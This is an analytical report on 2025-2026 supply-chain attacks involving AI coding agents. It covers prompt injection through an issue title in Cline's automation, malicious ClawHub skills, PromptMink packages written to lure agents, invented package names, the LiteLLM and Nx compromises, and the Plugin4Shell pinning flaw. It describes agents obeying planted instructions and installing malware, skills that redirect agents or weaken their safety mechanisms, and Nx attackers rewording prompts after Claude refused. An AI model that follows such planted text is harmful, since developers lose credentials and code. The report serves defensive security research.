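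The compromise required an unusual combination of mistakes: an agent that strangers could start, permission to run commands, a cache shared with the release job, and credentials that covered the finished product. It is unclear from one case how many popular projects have the same combination. An attacker does not need many of them, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that a small number of maintainer accounts could affect most of npm.

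### What Cline changed

On February 9, Cline removed the agents that handled issues and proposed code changes, and stopped its publishing jobs from loading files from the cache. Either change, made earlier, would have blocked the attack. After the unauthorized release, it revoked the correct token. It also told Khan that its slow response had been unacceptable and promised to handle security reports faster.

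According to Cline's advisory, the company also now publishes to npm through trusted publishing. The project's automation authenticates to npm with a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal. This is an improvement, but Likhith and Plate both found that legitimate Cline releases were already using trusted publishing when the attack happened. As far as Plate could tell from npm's records, the maintainers had left the older method switched on, and the stolen token still worked. npm recommends restricting the older method once trusted publishing is in place. Trusted publishing did help with detection, because version 2.3.0 lacked the usual proof of origin and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged its absence.

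### Was this just a permissions error?

One could argue that the attack had little to do with AI, because Cline let strangers start a process that could run any command and stored untrusted files where its release job would load them. Khan advised limiting the agent to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed. With those limits, the same hostile title might only have produced a silly comment on a bug report.

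*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated build systems, supports this view. It identifies two settings that determine whether a successful injection can reach a credential: whether the job leaves an access token in the agent's working folder, and which commands the agent may run. Both are ordinary security decisions. The attacker's history also supports this view. In an attack on the New Relic project that involved no language model, "glthub-actions" hid a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code) so that a carelessly written script would run it.

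But a programmer can permanently fix a script like New Relic's by making sure it always handles the name as plain text. A language model has no equivalent fix, because it has to read the issue title to do its job and cannot reliably distinguish instructions in it from the text it is meant to process. An ordinary program that sorted issues by keyword, even with the same permissions as Cline's agent, would not have run a stranger's software because of an English sentence.

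Cline could have prevented the attack by setting permissions properly, and that is the right fix. That doesn't mean the model was irrelevant, because permissions that are merely generous for an ordinary program are dangerous for an agent. An agent is more useful when it can run commands, so people who set up agents have a reason to grant broad permissions, and many maintainers will probably make this mistake.

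*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found related errors in a sample triage job that Google published for its Gemini agent and in a template for summarising issues in GitHub's official collection. Google corrected its sample after the researchers reported the problem. In both cases, the automation passed the model's answer to a later step that treated it as trustworthy, so a stranger's text could influence what that step did. Preventing the model from running commands would not have been enough, because the later step could still do the damage.

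## Malicious skills on the ClawHub registry

The Cline attack apparently needed only one agent to follow the attacker's instructions. In late January 2026, attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, where many people's agents could read them. Within weeks, security companies had published counts of malicious skills ranging from 76 to 1,184, but nobody has published a count of the people they harmed. Most of these skills delivered conventional malware.

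### What a skill is in practice

A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The file opens with the skill's name and a short description, then gives the agent instructions in ordinary language. For example, a skill for PDF files might specify which script to run to extract a table. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

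*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill. When a user's request seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and normally receives only the output, so the model has no record of what else the script did.

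A program calls a software library for a particular job, but a skill directs the agent itself and all the tools it can use. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious package usually runs when someone installs it or a program loads it, while a malicious skill acts in the middle of a task. Reading a password file can then look like part of setting up a login.

Users typically approve a skill once, and the approval carries over to later sessions. According to Li and colleagues, it still applies if the skill's author changes the instructions. The author can list the tools a skill uses, but in at least one major agent, listing a tool only removes its confirmation prompts, and all other tools remain available. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace. Only 770 had such a list, and 59%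 of those lists left out something the skill could do.

Harmless skills often need broad access too. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched ClawHub skills for signs of twelve kinds of powerful access, such as running commands or reading credentials. They found signs of at least one kind in 85% of the skills they could read, and signs of running commands in 58%. These figures are rough because the search mostly matched simple text patterns, but a reviewer clearly can't reject every skill that needs to run a command.

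### How little it took to publish one

In early February, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. Publishers did not have to prove who they were, and ClawHub did practically no security review. An attacker could prepare several accounts, wait a week and upload as many skills as a script could produce.

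The registry was also growing too fast for anyone to read every new skill. Snyk found that daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The next day, the security company Koi disclosed a campaign it named ClawHavoc. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of these to ClawHavoc.

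The attackers disguised the campaign's skills as things OpenClaw users might search for, including 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities. Another 29 skills had names resembling ClawHub's own command-line program. The attackers gave many of the skills long, professional-looking documentation, claiming that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program.

On Macs, the helper was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it was a trojan that could record keystrokes. The six skills outside the main campaign worked differently. Two contained a backdoor in otherwise working code, and another stole the file where the agent stored its credentials.

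The attackers published all of these skills as new listings, whereas the ChainDrop attackers took over npm packages that people already used. The ClawHub attackers therefore had to attract every victim themselves, which is probably why they published dozens of near-identical copies under slightly different names.

### Why the counts differ

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it examined | Malicious skills |
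|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 1 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| Koi | February 16 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 |
| Antiy CERT | February 5 | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |

Antiy CERT has the highest count because it included skills that ClawHub had already removed. It also counted "packages", which may include several versions of the same skill.

Snyk's researchers arrived at a much lower number, confirming 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 they analysed (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). They counted each skill once, however many versions it had, and included only cases they had checked by hand. Their scanner had flagged 534 skills for at least one critical problem, but they did not have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum.

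Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* reports that the security company Bitdefender judged 17% of the skills it analysed in February to be malicious and linked 199 to one user. The malicious share depends heavily on the date of the count, because both attackers and everyone else were uploading skills quickly. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled while their share of the registry fell from 12% to under 8%.

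The number of skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Antiy CERT traced its 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, some of which may have belonged to the same person. Two of the accounts uploaded 1,067 of the packages, or 90%, by posting copies. The difference between 341 and 1,184 is therefore weak evidence of how many people were attacking ClawHub.

Later studies of larger or different samples found lower rates. The security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026, far more than ClawHub holds, and found more than 3,000 malicious ones, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). That is about one in 300. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 85 of 2,362 ClawHub skills in July and August, or 3.6%. But they used a language model to judge the skills, and about a third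 of the suspect skills across the two marketplaces they studied were hacking tools, which can have legitimate uses.

### Prompt injection or ordinary malware?

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, and two security researchers reviewed each one. Of these, 607 (86.3%) included a request for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Only 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent's own goals, identity or instructions.

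One of those 12 used the agent's settings to run the attacker's code at the start of every later session. Two related skills tried to give the agent a new purpose, which included spreading the message to other agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had also found these two and thought they took "no malicious action per se", though the skills tried to weaken the agent's safety mechanisms.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also report that 91% of their 76 confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection. The gap between this figure and the 1.7% probably comes mostly from different definitions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, and they can put one skill in several categories. All 76 skills also contained malicious code. Guo and colleagues assign each skill one main behaviour, so a skill that deceives an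 agent into installing malware counts as malware delivery.

A fake prerequisite is a prompt injection if an agent reads the instruction and installs the program, but ordinary social engineering if a person does. Antiy CERT describes the ClawHavoc victims as people who downloaded files and copied commands themselves, and the Mac instructions seem written for a person. Other accounts mention both users and agents. Nobody has published data on who ran the installers, so it is unclear how many infections a more resistant model would have prevented.

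The 1.7% figure is also limited by how Guo and colleagues built their sample. They started from published reports and then looked for other skills by the same accounts, so large known campaigns make up much of the sample. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and attacks written only in natural language are the hardest to notice. Still, there is little sign that ClawHavoc depended on fooling models. The attackers mainly needed a registry that let them publish freely and users who trusted it.

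### Where the downloads go

ClawHub kept growing after the attacks. Xiong and Zhang compared copies of the registry from March 20 and June 22, reconstructing part of the March copy from later records. The number of listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days. People had created 63% of the June listings in March and April, and the surge had mostly ended by May. In mid-July, the registry had 68,096 listings.

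The June listings had 62.3 million downloads. The top 10% of skills received 46.93% of them, and the top 1% received 21.36%. The median skill had 515 downloads. The least popular half of skills still accounted for 18.79% of downloads, so attackers could reach some users there too.

For an attacker, these figures suggest two ways to reach people. A skill in the top 1% had about 20,000 downloads on average:

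62.3 million × 0.2136 ÷ 652 ≈ 20,400

That is about 40 times the median. An attacker could try to get one skill into that group or upload 40 ordinary ones, which takes almost no extra work with a script. The 40 skills would probably get fewer than 40 times the median downloads in total, because copies compete for the same users. One ClawHavoc account still had 60 packages available in early February, with a total of 14,285 downloads, or about 240 each.

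A more dangerous option is to take over a skill that is already popular. Its users have already approved it, and Li and colleagues warn that a malicious version could reach them as a routine update. None of the seven skill incidents they analyse involved such a takeover, but the method has worked on npm.

Downloads are concentrated in popular skills, which helps defenders somewhat. Careful review of the 10% of skills with the most downloads, about 6,500, would cover nearly half of all downloads. The rest are spread over more than 58,000 skills. Reviewers would also have to recheck popular skills whenever they changed, and 41% of listings already had more than one version.

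Reviewers who start with the most popular skills must also trust the download counts, which attackers can inflate. For this reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating popularity as a sign of security. Li and colleagues cite reports of automated accounts that downloaded malicious skills in bulk and left positive reviews. During ClawHavoc, one malicious skill reached the top of its category. Inflated counts attract real users and make it harder to estimate how many people an attack reached.

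Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 4.6% of the ClawHub skills in the lowest download group they sampled, and in 2.0% of those in the highest. More popular skills may therefore be somewhat safer on average. But they left the most popular skills out of their sample, and a single malicious listing among those could do the most damage.

Users leave little feedback that might warn others. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of listings had no stars or comments, and fewer than 2% had a comment. This is a little odd given the median of 515 downloads. Perhaps most users don't leave feedback, or perhaps many of the downloads came from crawlers, mirrors and security scanners.

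### What the registry changed

ClawHub's operators removed many of the malicious skills by hand in early February. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub automatically hides any skill that three different users report. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient. Reporting depends on users noticing a problem, and most skills attract no visible reaction.

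OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of many antivirus engines, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. VirusTotal also has a language model read the whole skill and summarise what it does. VirusTotal (2026) said it had already analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills this way. According to Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace*, ClawHub blocks downloads of skills rated malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones. ITDigest reports that ClawHub also rescans all active skills every day. However, OpenClaw said the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

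ClawHub added its own scanner, ClawScan, and in June announced a partnership with NVIDIA for further checks. These are improvements on a registry that had practically no review. But when Pandey and colleagues examined ClawHub that summer, they still found no mention in its documentation of mandatory review before publication.

Some other changes made it harder for outsiders to check the registry. The public archive of published skills that Xiong and Zhang relied on became inaccessible between March and June. ClawHub also stopped showing the text of user comments. Researchers who want to repeat the early counts now need copies saved at the time.

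### How reliable the scanners are

By June, ClawHub listings carried results from three scanners: VirusTotal, one based on a language model, and one that uses static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Xiong and Zhang found 61,990 listings with a clear result from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of the 61,990 listings.

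Disagreement alone doesn't show which scanner is right, since each looks for different things. Xiong and Zhang therefore had two people with software security experience label 180 skills without seeing the scanner results. After discussing their differences, the reviewers agreed that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 did not.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
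| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

Sensitivity is the share of skills the reviewers flagged that the scanner also flagged. Precision is the share of the scanner's flags that the reviewers agreed with, and specificity is the share of skills the reviewers cleared that the scanner also cleared. Even the most sensitive scanner missed about four in ten of the skills the reviewers flagged. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

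Xiong and Zhang could use only skills whose current files exactly matched an archived copy from March, which left 276 out of 61,990. They drew the 180 from that pool, and the percentages are weighted to represent it. The pool excludes skills that changed after March and any malware that ClawHub had removed by June, so it leaves out some of the scanners' successes. The reviewers also flagged anything that clearly deserved human review, a much broader category than malware. The test therefore does not show that VirusTotal misses three-quarters of malicious skills.

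Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the ClawHub skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. On a larger test set, made up mostly of attacks the researchers generated, it caught 21.6%. Antivirus services are good at recognising known malicious programs, many of which ClawHavoc distributed, but they have much less to recognise when the harm is in the wording of the instructions. ClawHub's scans also include VirusTotal's language model, so they may do better than these results suggest.

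In the same tests, VirusTotal wrongly flagged just 4 of 4,000 harmless skills. This understates its false-positive rate, because the researchers chose the harmless skills from ones that had passed ClawHub's own screening, which included VirusTotal.

More sensitive scanners raise many false alarms. The best scanner that Guo and colleagues tested caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 15,000 skills on a registry the size ClawHub was in June. Blocking them all would anger users, and reviewing them by hand would take a large staff.

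In February, ClawHub announced a policy of blocking only skills rated malicious, which avoids that problem. But Xiong and Zhang found that the language-model scanner had rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious, while VirusTotal had rated 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. If the policy was still in force, users could download almost all of the flagged skills after seeing a warning.

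Malicious skills still got past the new checks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two were Mac password stealers that used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them. Another was in a file so large that scanners might skip it.

The other two skills depended on the agent following their instructions. One made agents recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher money, and the publisher could change the products at any time. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency to buy a token that the operator had already bought at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five skills are too few to estimate a rate, but these two show attackers moving closer to real prompt injection.

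### What is known about victims

Neither Koi nor Antiy CERT published a count of infected machines. The 14,285 downloads of the 60 packages are the most specific public figure for ClawHavoc, but they cover only one account, and other accounts uploaded many more skills. As with Cline, there were probably far fewer victims than downloads, especially since some users may have downloaded a skill without installing the fake helper.

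A later campaign used another registry, skills.sh. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that one family of malicious skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, stresses that these are total downloads, not separate victims. The platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, but Li and colleagues note that copies remained in other collections and on users' machines. A skill is an ordinary folder of files, and a registry has no standard way to delete it from a user's computer once it is installed.

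The clearest evidence that a skill can spread prompt injection to many agents is a June 2026 experiment by researchers at Air Security. They got a skill accepted into a community collection and advertised it on Instagram. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents by their own count. The skill's own files were harmless, and every scanner cleared them. The hostile instructions came later, from an outside page that the skill directed agents to.

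Many ordinary skills also depend on outside pages. The same company scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, with 6.7 million installations in total, take instructions from outside sources that might change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a skill that has agents fetch new instructions every few hours from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They warn that the site's operator could use it to hijack the agents of 1.5 million users. There is no report of this happening, but anyone who broke into the site might be able to do the same without publishing anything on ClawHub.

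## Packages that agents install and malware that uses agents

People usually choose skills themselves, but coding agents often choose software packages without asking anyone. An attacker can publish a package that agents are likely to pick, or register a package name that a model has made up. Both methods appear to have worked on agents, though the well-documented cases are small. Much larger attacks on packages, such as the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026, did not require tricking a model.

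### How an agent chooses a package

Programmers often choose a new package by asking a colleague, searching a forum or taking a popular one. These habits are not very careful, but they make it hard for an unknown package to attract users. An agent can search the registry, read a few descriptions, install whatever seems to fit the task and carry on working. Some packages run code as soon as they are installed, so an attack may be over before the user sees that the project has a new dependency.

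An agent's choice of package depends partly on text that the package's publisher wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. It adds that agents may load new packages while they work, which exposes them to more untrusted code.

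A description can persuade an agent through false claims, without containing any instructions. The technique is closely related to prompt injection, but defences that look for hidden commands may miss it.

In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) points out another difference between deceiving agents and deceiving people. Attackers can find out in advance which descriptions work by running the same models that programmers use, but they can't rehearse on the programmer they hope to fool.

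### PromptMink

The security company ReversingLabs gave the name PromptMink to a malware campaign against developers of cryptocurrency software. Over seven months starting in September 2025, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly on npm. The malware stole credentials and files related to cryptocurrency. Later versions also copied whole software projects and gave the attackers remote access to some machines.

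The attackers put the bait and the malware in separate packages. The bait packages had working cryptocurrency functions and no malicious code. Each depended on many other packages, most of which were popular and harmless, but a few contained the malware. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on October 7, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and then updated a bait package to use it. The bait packages could stay online and build a reputation while the attackers replaced the malicious packages they depended on.

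ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. The Hacker News (2026) also links the group to the long-running Contagious Interview campaign and to a fraudulent IT worker scheme. The evidence is circumstantial. The attackers used a hosting service and server addresses typical of the group, targeted cryptocurrency and worked on a single package for six months. Many criminals target cryptocurrency, and anyone can use the hosting service. The overlap with malware from earlier campaigns that researchers had tied to North Korea is more convincing.

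North Korean interest in this kind of attack is at least well established. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages and said that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems.

Pezo suspects that agents were the intended victims, because the attackers published so many packages and boasted in the documentation about how well each one worked. But the attackers used language models to write much of their material. One documentation file still contained a model's question about whether to disguise that file too. Models often write long, enthusiastic documentation without being told who will read it, so the style is weak evidence of the attackers' intentions.

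ReversingLabs found two signs that agents had used the packages. In January 2026, a bot named Zora posted on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency token. It later explained that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. Zora's owner also commented on this, but CSO Online's *Supply-chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* (2026) notes that the attackers may have controlled the bot.

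The other sign is harder to fake. On February 28, someone added the same bait package to openpaw-graveyard, a cryptocurrency trading agent that appears to have been a hackathon project. The project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. This is good evidence that a coding agent helped bring the malware into a real project, but it doesn't show whether the model found the package itself or the developer asked for it by name.

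Pezo goes further and writes that the group's packages have fooled coding agents more often than people. Two cases can't support that without a count of human victims to compare them with. ReversingLabs also offers a tool that warns coding agents about dangerous packages, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. PromptMink seems to be a serious attempt to get agents to install malware, with one fairly well-supported success.

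### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Park's *Slopsquatting* describes how an attacker could publish malware under such a name on a public registry. Anyone who then followed the model's advice would install it.

In the best-documented example, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered an npm package called react-codeshift on January 14, 2026. The package had never existed before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it (Eriksen, 2026, *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). Eriksen's package was empty and therefore harmless, but it began to receive downloads.

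Eriksen's employer, the security company Aikido, traced the name to a batch of 47 skills that a language model had written. The model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the skills, and someone translated them into Japanese, without checking that the package existed.

The model had to make the mistake only once, because a name in a popular skill reaches every agent that follows the skill. Without such a skill, an attacker has to hope that many models invent the same name. Still, Aikido reports only a couple of downloads a day, which it attributes to agents, although security scanners also download npm packages. That is far fewer than 237 repositories might suggest, probably because most copies of a skill are rarely used.

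Websites can also spread unclaimed names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to such names on 120 domains, in files meant to guide language models. As a result, agents had installed code inside company networks.

There is less evidence that criminals have used an invented name successfully. OpenSourceMalware cites an npm package called Events Channel, which had 168,000 downloads and was still available after someone reported it. The case would be serious if agents made most of those downloads, but the total doesn't indicate who installed the package or why.

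An attacker may not need to wait for a model to make a mistake. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that text planted in shared instruction files could steer a wide range of agents toward packages the attacker chose.

### LiteLLM: a larger attack that fooled no model

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two corrupted versions on PyPI that stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of those versions in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

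A lower figure of about 47,000 comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. It therefore shouldn't be quoted as the total for the longer period. The two counts imply fairly similar rates:

46,996 ÷ 46 ≈ 1,020 downloads a minute

119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute

The sources disagree about when the quarantine began. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also says that PyPI acted after about 40 minutes. PyPI should know best because it runs the registry, and at LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions, 119,000 downloads would take longer than 40 minutes. LiteLLM's warning to users covers an even longer period, up to 16:00 UTC. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the corrupted versions had been deleted by then.

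As with Cline, the number of affected machines was probably much lower than the number of downloads. But this malware stole credentials rather than just installing an unwanted program. One of its two versions started stealing them as soon as it was installed, and FutureSearch counted 23,142 downloads of that version through pip, Python's standard installer. People noticed the malware because a bug made it start more and more copies of itself. Without that bug, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

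The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. PyPI says the compromised scanner exposed a publishing token. LiteLLM gives the same cause, but more cautiously. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to the Trivy compromise of March 19. According to Akamai (2026), the attackers had stolen a token from Trivy three weeks earlier through a misconfigured automated job on GitHub.

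FutureSearch instead blames a malicious scanner from the security company Checkmarx. It seems to have confused two attacks in the same campaign. Datadog Security Labs lists a Checkmarx product as another target, and the LiteLLM malware sent some of its stolen data to a web address that imitated Checkmarx's name.

None of these steps required a language model to follow planted text. Agents may have made some of the downloads, but a person or a build server that installed the same version got the same malware. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified exact versions of its packages.

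LiteLLM strengthened its release process afterwards but was compromised again on October 21, when its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges. A signature can confirm that a package came through the official process, but this offers little protection if attackers control that process.

### Nx: malware that asked AI tools for help

An attack in August 2025 on Nx, a popular tool for building software, used agents in a different way. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025), attackers exploited a flaw in one of Nx's automated jobs on GitHub and stole an npm publishing token. Kurmi (2025) reports that the corrupted versions they published stayed online for just over five hours.

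The malware collected credentials with ordinary code. It also checked whether the victim had a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and prompted any it found to look for sensitive files. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools. The malware was already running on the machine and gave the agent instructions directly, so the attack didn't depend on outside text tricking an agent that was working on something else.

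The conventional part of the attack caused most of the damage. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the attack publicly exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 distinct, verified credentials. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

The AI part of the attack was much less successful. Wiz examined data from more than a thousand victims and found that about half had at least one of the agents installed. Some agents weren't configured properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned about 15 harmless files. The attackers reworded the request during the attack, and one change led to more refusals.

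The agents helped steal files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets among the 20,000 files taken this way. If that number can be compared with the total of 2,000 verified credentials, the agents contributed at most about 5% of the total.

Those agents are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Newer agents can search a machine more competently, but they may also refuse more often. Either way, an agent that reads a victim's files adds little to malware that can already read them.

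Some later malware has instead used the software around the model. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes the Miasma worm, which changed the settings of coding agents, editors and package managers so that its code could run when a developer opened a project or installed the project's packages. This method doesn't require the model to follow malicious instructions.

### Does prompt injection add much to ordinary malware?

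The evidence so far supports a sceptical answer. Attackers compromised more than 500 npm packages in just three campaigns in 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs. Another campaign, in May 2026, hit more than 170, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). By contrast, there is one fairly solid case of an agent adding PromptMink's bait to a project. Ordinary code is also more reliable than a prompt, which an agent may refuse to follow.

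Attackers don't need prompt injection to steal a publishing credential either. The Nx and Trivy attackers exploited badly configured GitHub jobs, much as Cline's attacker apparently did, but without a language model. Once an attacker can publish a new version of a popular package, adding hostile text for agents to read would usually be a waste of effort.

Some evidence suggests that text can get past tools that look for malicious code. On ClawHub, VirusTotal was far better at catching skills that delivered malware than skills that stole credentials in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that prompt-injection detectors either missed most of the malicious instruction files in the study or raised many false alarms.

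This advantage disappears if the text only persuades an agent to install ordinary malware, because scanners can still find the malware. npm removed several of PromptMink's malicious packages for this reason, and the attackers had to keep disguising the code in new ways. Text is much harder to detect when the agent does the harm itself with tools it is supposed to have, for example by sending a private file to the wrong address.

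Agents change which packages might be installed. A build server may fetch a new version of a package that someone has already chosen, whereas an agent can add a package that nobody on the project has heard of. This change matters more than the lack of review, since build servers and many people also install packages without review, as the LiteLLM downloads showed.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, which has been a slow way to find victims because the publishers have to wait for someone to install them. The eight malicious npm packages that Arghire described got only a third as many downloads in three years as the corrupted LiteLLM versions got in one morning. If agents choose unknown packages because the documentation sounds right, attackers could reach many more people without first breaking into a popular project.

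PromptMink was apparently an attempt to do this. Its limited results suggest that the method has not yet worked on a large scale, though there could be many more victims among private projects, which leave no public trace.

The method also weakens the defence of waiting a few days before installing a new release, which PyPI recommends to developers so that researchers have time to find malware. A three-day wait would have protected people from the corrupted LiteLLM versions in March. But it would have done little against one of the PromptMink packages, which first appeared in October 2025 and was still receiving new malicious versions the following March.

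### Official advice on approved packages and human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep a trusted registry, meaning their own list of outside components they have checked, not a public catalogue like npm. They say organisations should let agents use only approved versions of approved tools, and check regularly that these are still secure. The guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on May 1, also recommends writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

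The agencies want a person to approve an agent's high-stakes actions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for sensitive actions and checks on third-party tools. Similarly, CSO Online advises against letting agents install any dependency that a developer has not reviewed.

An approved list is probably the stronger of the two measures. It would stop an agent from installing PromptMink's bait or an invented package name, however convincing the description. Human approval depends on the person paying attention, which most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do. A developer who sees an unfamiliar package name has even less reason for suspicion, because the name may look ordinary.

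The list has to specify versions as well as names, or it would let through the next corrupted release of an approved package like LiteLLM. But fixing versions delays updates, and PyPI warns that developers who delay updates also need a way to get urgent security fixes quickly. Someone also has to keep checking and updating the list, which a large company can pay for more easily than a volunteer who maintains a popular package alone.

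The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few software developers seem to follow it, since so many run coding agents on machines that hold their credentials.

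## Flaws shared by competing coding agents

An approved list protects a company only if its agents install the versions on the list. In September 2026, researchers showed that four competing coding agents had failed to check this. Several cases from 2026 suggest that rival agents often have the same weaknesses, so an attack may work against more than one of them. If every product had its own weaknesses, an attack on Claude Code, the most popular one, could directly affect at most the 39% of developers who use it at work. Most of the attacks in these cases, however, depended on conditions that would keep the number of victims far below the number of users.

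### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where agents can download each plugin. It can also "pin" a plugin by recording the 40-character identifier of one exact version of its code. Someone reviews that version, and agents should then install only that version, even if the plugin's author later publishes another.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code that compares the download with the pin and stops if they differ.

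This is an ordinary software flaw, not prompt injection, because no model had to read or obey anything. It still matters for reach, because a malicious plugin can run on every machine that installs it, even where the agent would refuse every planted instruction. A plugin also has all the permissions of the agent's user. An attacker could use one to deliver conventional malware or to put hostile text among the instructions that the agent trusts.

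The attacker first needed control of a plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the plugin's author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, points out that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the malicious code could then arrive without any action by the user.

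The main version of the attack worked only on plugins stored outside GitHub, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server, because GitHub's own rules happen to block it. Those rules did not block the attack on Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different flaw.

### How the vendors responded

AIR Security found the flaw in May, told all four vendors in June and published its report on September 17.

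| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix on June 17 |
| Codex | AIR Security verified OpenAI's fix on August 12 |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not fix the flaw, because it is retiring the product |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had announced no fix by late September |

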